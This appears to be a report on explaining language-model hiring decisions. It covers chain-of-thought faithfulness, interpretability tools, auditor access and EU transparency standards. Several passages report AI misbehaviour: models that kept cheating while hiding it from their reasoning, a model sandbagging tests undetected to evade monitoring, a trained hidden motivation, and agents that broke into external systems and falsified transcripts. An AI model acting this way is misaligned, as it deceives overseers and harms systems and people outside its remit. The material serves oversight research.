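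In a 2025 paper on monitoring reasoning models, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning openly in its chain of thought about cheating on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing about it.

Rewarding only final answers avoids this pressure, but it doesn't reward openness either. Young reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, such training made chains of thought somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off. When the training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

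It is unclear how many of the failures in current models come from training of this kind. If models had learned to leave out reasons that sound unfair, their explanations would probably mislead most about sex, race and age. Mayne and colleagues found no such pattern when models predicted people's incomes. Changing a person's education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, whereas changing their sex, race or age made almost no difference. They conclude that models mostly have trouble putting their criteria into words. The 63 CVs in Karvonen and Marks's experiment better fit the idea that models learned to leave out unfair-sounding reasons, since gender and race are easy to put into words and the model never mentioned either.

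### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Some developers do not show customers the chain of thought, or show only a summary. Outside checks then depend on text that may leave out what the original contained. For *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), researchers searched for mentions of a hint in 10,506 cases where the hint had changed an open-weight model's answer. They searched the chain of thought and the visible answer separately:

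| | Visible answer mentions the hint | Visible answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Chain of thought omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

A reader with access to the chain of thought would have found the hint in about 88% of cases, and a reader who saw only the answer in about 33%. Both figures probably overstate faithfulness, because a text can mention a hint without stating that it affected the answer. In Young's similar comparison, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. The applicant receives only the visible sentence, so the figures for answers alone are the relevant ones for her.

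A summary also makes omissions hard to trace. If the auditor adds a career break and the score falls, but the summary does not mention the break, she cannot tell whether it was missing from what the model wrote or was lost in summarising. She can still do the first three steps of the changed-factor test, which need only inputs and answers. But the fourth step measures the faithfulness of the summary, which the developer could change by rewriting the summarising instructions, without changing the model.

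There is also a good argument against showing the raw text to every customer. A developer that publishes it has a reason to make it presentable, and training the model to write presentable text brings back the problem with the graders. Giving auditors the original under a duty of confidentiality would avoid most of this pressure.

### What developers report

Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Reporting has since improved, though mostly on related properties. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes a passage in which OpenAI refers to its "standard CoT monitorability evaluations" and compares a new model with earlier ones, so OpenAI seems to measure monitorability regularly.

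OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and it stresses that its concerns rest largely on adversarial tests like these. GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the model in November 2026.

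Anthropic reports how well its models can control what they write in their reasoning, and ranks Claude Mythos 5.1 among the most capable it has tested. A model with that ability may not use it to leave anything out, so this is not a faithfulness rate and readers cannot compare it with OpenAI's results. Both companies mainly look for misbehaviour, so a recruitment company that wants to know how often the model's stated reasons for its assessments of job applications are accurate has to run the changed-factor test itself.

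Of the standards documents covered earlier, TS 6254 comes closest to these measures with its definition of behavioural accuracy, but the definition does not require a comparison with what people could predict unaided.

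## Tools that read a model's internals, and the shared infrastructure for them

The changed-factor test does not show the steps between the CV and the score. Interpretability researchers look for those steps in activations, the vectors that a model computes for each token. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can copy every activation, but working out what they mean is hard.

### Splitting activations into features

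A single number in one of these vectors rarely represents a single concept, such as a gap in employment. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than the vector has numbers, so each concept is a direction (a pattern across many numbers), and the directions overlap.

Suppose a vector of two numbers has to represent three concepts, each with its own direction: career break (1, 0), team leadership (−0.5, 0.87) and forklift licence (−0.5, −0.87). A CV with only a career break, at strength 2, gives the vector (2, 0). Adding a forklift licence at the same strength changes the vector to (1, −1.73), and a reader can't tell from either number alone which concepts are present.

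A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo this mixing. It turns a vector $x$ into a much longer list $f$, whose entries are called features, and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d f+b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers train the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ on a large collection of activations to make this quantity small:

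$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second penalizes active features, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researchers choose, so the autoencoder learns to represent each vector with only a few features.

In the two-number example, an autoencoder could compare each vector with the three directions. For (2, 0), the results are 2, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 2, 0 and 0, and the rebuilt vector matches the original exactly. For (1, −1.73), the results are 1, −2 and 1, which become 1, 0 and 1. The autoencoder finds the right two concepts, but at half their true strength. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, which leaves more room between directions, and newer designs reduce this error, but some error always remains in practice.

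The general method is called dictionary learning. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* gives "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" as examples of the concepts a model might represent. Training does not name the features, so a researcher or another language model reads the texts in which a feature is most active and writes a label. The label is a hypothesis, because a feature labelled "career break" might also respond to gap years, parental leave and the closing dates of shops.

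Researchers disagree about whether features are the right unit of analysis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for a famous early image model. On this view, researchers can understand most neurons directly, without training a second network, in models of up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, but if it holds up, a standard that defined "feature" as the output of a sparse autoencoder would use the wrong unit.

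### From features to an attribution graph

A feature describes one point in the model's calculation. To find out what the model does with a feature, researchers have to trace it through the layers, which is difficult with sparse autoencoders. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* explains that sparse autoencoder features are typically combinations of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. A map of the connections between features therefore becomes too large to manage, or confuses what is true of one input with what is true in general.

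A transcoder avoids this by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input, using a small number of active features. An MLP layer is the part of a Transformer that processes each token's vector separately. *Circuit Tracing* introduces a cross-layer version, in which a feature can also contribute to later layers. Anthropic's researchers substitute these features for the MLP neurons to get a "replacement model" that approximately reproduces the original. The one they built for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features.

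For each prompt, the researchers add error nodes to make up the difference between the two models, and copy the attention weights from the original. With those weights fixed, the input to a feature $t$ is, apart from a constant, a plain sum over earlier nodes $s$:

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier node and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows and omits the minor ones. It includes the steps between input and output, which a set of Shapley values does not.

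Reading the connections between features once, for all prompts, is hard even with perfect features, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The features must share a limited number of dimensions, so two that never occur together can have a strong connection that is useless or even harmful to the model. Someone reading only the weights could mistake such a connection for part of the model's reasoning.

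### One graph, step by step

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". It could have memorised this, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The researchers proceeded as follows:

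1. They computed the attribution graph for the prompt and labelled its features by reading the texts that activate them.
2. They grouped related features under names such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".
3. They followed the arrows. "Dallas" led to "Texas" and "capital" led to "say a capital", and both of these led to "say Austin". There was also a shortcut alongside the two-step route.
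4. They returned to the original model and suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital.
5. They took the "California" features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and substituted them for the "Texas" features. The model answered "Sacramento".

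The last step is the most convincing, because a memorised sentence about Dallas could hardly produce the capital of California. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. They give most weight to changes in the model's answer, because their method of intervening automatically produces some of the agreement between graph and experiment.

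Each arrow has a number showing how much it contributes to the node it points to. Suppose "say Austin" received 6 from "Texas", 3 from "say a capital", 2 through the shortcut and 1 from error nodes. "Texas" would account for half of the input, and a twelfth would be unexplained. A regulator could ask for the unexplained share with every graph, although a low share would not prove that the labels were right.

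A graph confirmed in this way comes closer to a rationale in the ISO/IEC sense than anything the model writes about itself, because it identifies causes of the output. For the applicant ranked 41st, an auditor could suppress the features for a career break just before the model writes the score and see whether the score rises from 40. If the auditor instead deleted the words "career break" from the CV, the model might still infer a break from the dates.

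Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At that rate, about 27 of the 110 rejected applicants would get a useful graph, and probably fewer, because the product's 3,000-token input is far longer than a sentence about Dallas. The published examples are successes, and even they capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graph also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't show why the model connected the career break with the job description.

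### Translating activations into text

Reading an attribution graph takes training, but newer tools produce explanations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original.

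The method needs no examples of correct explanations, which nobody could supply. But the training does not explicitly reward truthful or even readable text. If the verbalizer wrote "blue" whenever an activation encoded a career break, and the reconstructor learned this code, the reconstructed activation would match the original just as well. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions still became more informative during training, for example by revealing a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it.

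Anthropic used the tool on its own models in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the tool's descriptions suggested that 16% of the time the model suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a popular programming benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. The low figure for real conversations suggests that the tool doesn't report suspicion indiscriminately, but it doesn't establish that the 26% figure is correct.

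A stricter test used a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motivation, so the right answer was known. AI agents with access to the new tool, but not to the training data, identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents with only other interpretability tools succeeded in less than 3%.

The descriptions can also be false. One wrongly listed "Wearing my white jacket" as a phrase in the text. Anyone can catch such an error by checking the text, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool also requires a lot of computation because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens per activation, describing one layer's activations for the applicant's 3,000 input tokens would take 900,000 tokens.

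Suppose the description of the activation just before her score reads "candidate with an employment gap, moderate fit". This would be evidence that the model represented the gap, but not that the gap lowered the score, because a model can represent a fact without using it. To test that, the auditor could delete "with an employment gap" from the description and have the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. The auditor would then subtract the first version's activation from the edited version's and add the result to the model's original activation. If the score rose, the gap had probably lowered it.

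A tool that needs less computation, the Jacobian lens, uses a single table of numbers at each layer to read out the concepts the model represents there. A Jacobian records how much each output would change if each internal number changed slightly, and the lens averages Jacobians over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters and discards the clusters that give poor readings. This version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the work like a colleague's preliminary results, a sensible caution for anyone considering writing the tool into a standard.

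### Libraries, a website and shared computers

Much of this work depends on free tools that universities, non-profit groups and companies maintain.

| Part | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| TransformerLens | A library that loads many open models into one common layout, with a name for each place where a researcher can read or change an activation |
| NNsight | A library that does the same job on a model's original code, and can send the experiment to another computer |
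| circuit-tracer | Code for computing attribution graphs on open models and testing them by intervention |
| Neuronpedia | A website where people can look up features, see the texts that activate them, change their strength and share graphs |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Remote access to large open models and their activations |

The Fabric, which the US National Science Foundation funds and Northeastern University leads, keeps large models running on shared machines because few auditors own equipment that can run them. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte processors can hold. A researcher writes a short NNsight program specifying which activations to read or alter, and the Fabric runs it and returns the results.

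Anthropic has released code for its text-translation method and trained versions for several open models. Neuronpedia hosts demonstrations of that method and the improved Jacobian lens. If the recruitment product used an open model, an auditor could try most of these techniques at little cost. But the common versions describe only the exact model they were made for, so if the software company had trained the model further on hiring decisions, someone would have to check whether the published features still worked.

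### What the benchmarks found

Tools that look good in selected examples may do badly in a systematic comparison. SAEBench, released by Adam Karvonen and colleagues in 2025, compares sparse autoencoders on eight measures, covering how interpretable their features are, how well they separate concepts, and how useful they are for practical tasks such as making a model forget something. The team tested more than 200 autoencoders of eight types. Most earlier work relied on reconstruction error and the number of active features, but improving these did not reliably improve results in practice. The Matryoshka type, which learns broad features before finer ones, did slightly worse on these usual measures but much better at separating concepts.

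MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, came out the same year. Aaron Mueller and colleagues used four tasks across five models to test whether each method could find the connections responsible for a behaviour and whether it could locate a particular variable, such as the digit carried in a sum. For locating variables, a method trained with the variable's known values performed best, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the raw numbers in the model's vectors.

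AxBench, from Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford, compares sparse autoencoders with an even simpler method, which finds the direction for a concept by averaging the activations for texts that contain it and subtracting the average for texts that do not. This method detected concepts with a score of about 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, while sparse autoencoders scored about 0.70. When the aim was to make a model write about a concept, asking it to in the prompt scored about 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.17 for the autoencoders. Part of the gap in detection came from unreliable feature labels, since choosing features using labelled examples closed most of it.

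The simple method is also useful in hiring. Karvonen and Marks, whose experiment with realistic CVs appears in the previous section, located directions related to race and gender inside the models and neutralised them while the models processed the applications. They did this without a complete account of how the models assess a CV. The difference in interview rates always fell below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below one.

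But subtraction requires texts with and without the concept. An auditor who already suspects career breaks should probably use subtraction together with the changed-factor test. Autoencoders and text descriptions are more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as long as the auditor checks the results with a simpler method.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has been easier.

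Lindsey also gives reasons mostly unrelated to the difficulty. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants to know what they were computing when they did so. The company now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says these are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

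Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring the results. A standards body that required a full mechanistic explanation would therefore be asking for something two leading teams no longer treat as their main goal. It could reasonably ask for evidence on a narrower point, such as whether a given factor is active inside the model when it writes a score.

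### What a laboratory would need

Even a narrow requirement would need agreed ways of recording and checking results. No standards body appears to have a project on file formats for features and graphs, reference models for testing these tools, or the tools' error rates. The closest thing to a common graph format is the one that circuit-tracer produces and Neuronpedia can display, but its developers can change it at any time.

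A format for features would have to record more than the autoencoder's parameters. TransformerLens, for example, has by default rearranged some of a model's parameters when loading it. The model's predictions stay the same, but some of its activations change, so an autoencoder trained on one version can give wrong readings on the other. The file therefore needs to identify the exact model, the layer, the position within it and any rescaling of the vectors. Otherwise, two laboratories could follow the same written procedure on the same CV and get different results.

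Two laboratories might disagree even with perfect files. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Each autoencoder had 131,000 features, but only about 30% were shared. One laboratory might find a "career break" feature where another finds separate features for parental leave and unemployment. Neither would necessarily be wrong, but an assessor could not treat a missing feature as evidence that the model ignores career breaks. A test method would have to specify one published autoencoder for everyone to use, or require agreement across several.

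Reference models would help establish which tools work. Tracr, a program from Google DeepMind, converts short human-written programs into Transformers, so the correct explanation is known in advance. InterpBench trains somewhat more realistic models to follow a known structure, and MIB uses one of them. All these models are tiny compared with a commercial model, and a tool that succeeds on them may fail on a large one. Anthropic's model with a hidden motivation is more realistic, but the researchers know only what they trained it to do, not the mechanism by which it does it. For recruitment, a laboratory could train a model to penalise career breaks and measure how often each tool detects the penalty. It would need a second model without the penalty to count false alarms.

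Those false alarms can make up a large share of a tool's findings. Suppose a career break lowered the scores of 20 of the 110 rejected applicants, and a tool detects 90% of these cases but also reports an effect in 10% of the others. It would flag 18 applicants correctly and 9 wrongly, so a third of its findings would be false. Nobody has established either rate for the tools described here on job applications. Anthropic's "about a quarter" doesn't provide either rate, because it measures how often researchers were satisfied with a graph, and a satisfying graph can still be wrong.

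### Access to closed models

All of these tools need access to a model's activations, and most also need to change them. The developers of the leading commercial models sell access to outputs but not to activations, so an outside auditor can rerun the applicant's CV through such a model but cannot look for a career-break feature or check a published graph. Anthropic's researchers could study Claude 3.5 Haiku this way because Anthropic owns it.

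An investigation in the summer of 2026 showed how little access outsiders may have even after a serious incident. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, as Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable*. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. Activations would have been a useful second source, though Henry concedes that the tools for reading an episode of this length and complexity are immature.

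Developers have reason to refuse auditors access to a closed model's parameters and activations, since someone with the parameters can copy the model, and someone who can read enough activations may be able to imitate it. But an auditor does not need a copy of either. The National Deep Inference Fabric already runs users' experiments on models kept on its own machines and returns only the results. A developer could offer the same service for a closed model, limit how much data each experiment returns, and record every request. The auditor would still need to confirm that the experiment ran on the model that customers use, perhaps by checking that the model reproduces outputs from the logs.

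European law leaves room for access to a model's activations but does not explicitly require it. The AI Act lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means in order to evaluate it. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the EU's AI Office to enforce access to that information. Neither provision mentions activations. The applicant's own auditor cannot use these powers, and the software company cannot grant the auditor access because it does not have that access itself.

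## How Europe is writing its transparency standard

How much the software company must tell the employer about its product may soon depend on an unfinished European standard. Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The Act leaves the technical detail to CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee for AI, JTC 21, has been drafting it since 2024.

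### What Article 13 asks for

AESIA (2025) reproduces the whole article in a guide to transparency. The provider must supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions for use. These must cover the system's accuracy, foreseeable risks, planned changes and hardware needs, and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs. The instructions are for the deployer, here the employer. They address the applicant's interests only indirectly, because they must also describe risks to fundamental rights and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

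Two items on the list concern explanation. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's technical capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output" and include information that helps deployers interpret the output.

It is unclear how much this requires. A recruiter who sees a score of 40 might need to know only that scores run from 0 to 100 and that two runs of the same application can differ by several points. That would let her interpret the score without knowing what caused it. Or she might also need to know that a career break lowered it. The words "where applicable" are unclear too, since a provider whose product cannot explain its scores could argue that it has no capability to describe. A good standard would settle both what the recruiter must be told and whether such a provider is exempt.

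### From request to presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard normally goes through these steps:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request.
2. A working group of JTC 21 writes a draft.
3. The national standards bodies put the draft out for public enquiry, then comment and vote on it.
4. The working group goes through the comments and revises the draft.
5. The national bodies hold a formal vote.
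6. The Commission assesses the finished standard against the Act and the request.
7. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
8. Providers that follow the standard then have a presumption of conformity.

The European Commission first requested standards in May 2023, over a year before the EU published the AI Act, and updated the request in June 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists logging, transparency for users and human oversight as separate items among the areas requested.

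The quality management standard prEN 18286 is a useful example of the enquiry because it is ahead of the others. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. The national bodies could vote and comment during those 12 weeks, and 17 partner and liaison organisations, such as the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), could also comment. Anyone else comments through a national body.

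The European Commission described its role in a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They advise on the law but have no vote and do not draft. For the final assessment, the Commission plans to use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a requirement should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. It should concern the product, not the provider's competence or resources, and it should not repeat the law inappropriately.

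Requirements for explanations are hard to write in a way that meets this checklist. "The provider shall ensure that recruiters can interpret each score" would probably fail, because it repeats Article 13 and leaves each assessor to decide what counts as interpreting. "The provider shall employ an expert in explainability" would fail too, because it concerns the provider's staff.

Under Article 40 of the Act, a company that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. If only part of the standard is cited, the presumption extends only to the requirements covered by that part, according to the European Commission's 2025 request. Annex ZA of each standard shows which clauses correspond to which articles. If the transparency standard covered the instructions for use but not explanations, the software company would not be presumed to comply on explanations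 by following it. A company may also show by other means that it complies. Even after a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can object to it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

### One draft becomes three

CEN began the project in April 2024. At first, a single document, prEN 18229-1, was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. A comment period in CEN's committee on this version closed that November. In May 2025, CEN started a second part on accuracy and robustness.

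The combined draft was split up. In March 2026, CEN approved a third part titled "Transparency and human oversight", which would have left logging on its own. Within a few months, transparency and human oversight were also separated, and transparency had the number previously assigned to accuracy and robustness.

| Number | Title in 2025 | Title since mid-2026 | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
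| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging | Enquiry opened in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency | Under development, with no public record of an enquiry |
| prEN 18229-3 | None | Human oversight | German enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |

Standard numbers in older documents can be misleading. AESIA's guide of December 2025 recommends "prEN 18229-1" as a reference on transparency, but the draft sold under that number today is about logging.

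CEN's catalogue entries give no reason for the split, but the split allowed logging and human oversight to go to enquiry without waiting for transparency. Transparency may have been the hardest of the three to agree on, or it may simply have come last in the queue. Even the part covering logging reached enquiry 15 months after the February 2025 target date given in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.

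### What is public about Part 2

Very little is public about CEN's Part 2, the part most relevant to this report. According to its scope statement, it provides "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for transparency of AI systems". It is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and it is not specific to any sector. The scope statement does not mention explanations or language models.

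The word "requirements" is at least promising, since ISO/IEC TS 6254 contains none. The scope of the original combined draft included only "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular sectors. The new wording drops "high-level", so the requirements may have become more specific, though a scope statement is weak evidence of that.

JTC 21 also appears to be giving language models little separate attention. In July 2026, Portail Qualité counted 35 JTC 21 standards under development. None of the major ones it lists has language models or generative AI in its title, although two deal with computer vision. The corresponding list for the ISO/IEC committee has two projects on generative AI, one on the quality of its output and one on its risks. Part 2 could still cover language models under a general title, as the Act itself does.

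ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) states that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements and refers readers to their national standards body. Only people who join their national committee can read the drafts before the enquiry.

### What Part 3 does for the recruiter

Part 3 is further along. CEN's draft went on sale in Germany on 7 August 2026, from €105.20, with two months for comments. The free table of contents shows that CEN put some of the material on interpreting outputs in this part, under clause 5.6, "interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools". The clause takes up about a page, with one subclause on support for the people the deployer designates to oversee the system and another on their training material. Later clauses cover functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output.

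The preceding clause deals with automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and includes a subclause on testing for it. Suppose the software company tests its recruitment product by giving recruiters 100 scored applications, 20 of them with plainly wrong scores. The recruiters correct 12 of the wrong scores when they don't see the model's written reasons, but only seven when they do. The reasons would then be making oversight worse, however clear they were, and the company could find this out without knowing whether any of them was faithful.

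Because the material is split, the software company will have to follow at least two standards for a single document, the instructions for use. Part 3 has its own clause on these instructions, and Article 13 requires them to include the measures that help deployers interpret outputs. If Part 2 and Part 3 define "interpretation" differently, the company will have trouble conforming to both.

### Why the standards are late

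CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then the extended one of August 2025, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, last updated by its research service on 21 October 2026. The delay was partly because the drafters started from a request that preceded the final Act, so the requirements were still changing as they worked.

In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft and criticised the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The combined draft on logging, transparency and human oversight was in preparation at the time, but the Commission has not said publicly which criticisms applied to it.

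Agreement also takes time. A presentation on JTC 21 in a 2025 document from the Council of the EU describes the committee's secretariat as paying "extraordinarily close attention" to building consensus. The presentation includes a request that national bodies support newly appointed experts and send high-quality comments that reflect a national consensus, which suggests that many comments fell short of this.

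In autumn 2025, the technical board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's work made two decisions to speed up the standards for the Act, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). The first, on 30 September, postponed proposals for new projects so that JTC 21 could concentrate on those standards. The second was the permission to skip the formal vote. CEN and CENELEC hoped this would deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026, according to the summary of their announcement in Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*.

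They have delivered one, the quality management standard, now EN 18286:2026. Portail Qualité already listed it as published in July, while the Parliament's research service dates its publication to October. Neither source clearly records a citation in the Official Journal.

Skipping the vote saves months but makes the enquiry more important. The enquiry may be the public's first look at Part 2 and the last vote before publication. If the draft does not address whether a model's stated reasons are faithful, critics will have 12 weeks to notice and persuade enough national bodies to vote against it.

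### The new dates

The missing standards were one of the official reasons for the 2026 amendments to the Act. Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). They postponed the duties for systems such as recruitment software from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they postponed the duties from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

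The Commission originally proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that standards were available, and no later than these dates. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but Article 13 will now apply to the recruitment product in December 2027 whether or not Part 2 exists.

The timing could be tight. The quality management standard was published six to nine months after its enquiry ended, depending on which source has the right date. If the enquiry on Part 2 opened on 1 February 2027, it would close on 26 April, and at the same pace the standard would be published between late October 2027 and late January 2028. The Commission would still have to assess and cite it. The software company would have a few weeks at best to adapt its product, and might well have to design it before the final text is available.

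In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only buy the EU time. Raposo, a legal scholar, mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which the delay does not change. One can reject that objection and still accept that the delay only buys time, because the extra 16 months do not make it any easier to say what a sufficiently transparent language model would be.

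### If no adequate standard arrives

As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" through an implementing act, a legal measure that it adopts under powers the Act gives it. It may do so if, for example, the standards bodies miss the deadline, or if their standards do not follow the request or do too little for fundamental rights. Even then, it may act only if no suitable standard has a reference in the Official Journal and none is likely to get one within a reasonable time.

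Following a common specification gives a provider the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. Common specifications are harder to ignore than standards, because a provider that doesn't follow one must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a standard on the same requirements, it repeals the specification or the overlapping part.

CEN and CENELEC have missed the deadline twice, so the first condition looks easy to meet. The second is more debatable while drafts are still under enquiry. In February 2026, the Commission said it had no plans for common specifications and might fill the gap with guidance, but would reconsider if a finished standard failed its assessment.

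The Commission's reluctance to write its own specification on explanations is understandable, because its officials would face the same technical difficulties as JTC 21 with fewer engineers. But the Commission would have to publish the specification as law, free of charge, and could not easily leave out a contested question just because the national bodies disagreed.

### Spain's interim guidance

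Some national authorities have issued their own guidance before the harmonised standards are ready. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, wrote its transparency guide with companies and experts in a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out the new rules under supervision. The guide is not legally binding, and AESIA presents it as practical help until the standards are ready. The agency planned to revise it after the amendments to the Act.

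AESIA's guide defines a transparent system as one that everyone who creates or interacts with it can fully interpret and understand throughout its life cycle. No large language model meets that definition. The definition also merges transparency with explainability, which ISO/IEC keep separate, and is far stricter than Article 13, which requires only sufficient transparency towards deployers.

AESIA's 12 practical measures are more modest. They include being open about data, moving from general information to particulars, adapting the language to the audience and limiting complexity. Two come close to addressing the questions that matter to the applicant. One is to use causes and rely as little as possible on correlations. The other is to use counterfactuals, which tell people what would have changed the result.

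One of the guide's running examples is a system that awards financial aid to families. AESIA imagines a family that receives only a "NO" and concludes that nobody could trust such a system. It says the people concerned have a right to know the criteria and the circumstances in which the decision could have been different. This goes beyond Article 13, which gives the family nothing directly, and is closer to the right to an explanation in Article 86.

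The software company can follow the advice on counterfactuals by rerunning applications with details changed. The advice on causes is much harder to follow, because the company did not choose the patterns its language model learned. The guide's self-assessment questionnaire may help the company prepare, but completing it would not create a presumption of conformity.

### How ISO/IEC texts enter European standards

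JTC 21's official scope includes considering whether to adopt international standards, including those of the ISO/IEC committee SC 42. It can adopt a text unchanged, adapt it, or write its own document and borrow definitions. In the quality management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), each borrowed definition ends with its source and a note of any changes.

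The changes can be substantial. In ISO 9000, "quality" is the degree to which an object's characteristics fulfil requirements, which can include customer expectations. JTC 21 changed this to fulfilling *regulatory* requirements, and added that quality includes protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring tool could therefore satisfy every employer who buys it and still have poor quality in the European sense because it treats applicants unfairly.

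International standards have proved difficult to adopt unchanged in support of the Act. The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management. The two define "risk" differently, and their management systems have different purposes. In 2024, JTC 21 declined to develop two other key standards jointly with ISO/IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024). For logging, the European draft is a compromise that builds on the international one, ISO/IEC 24970.

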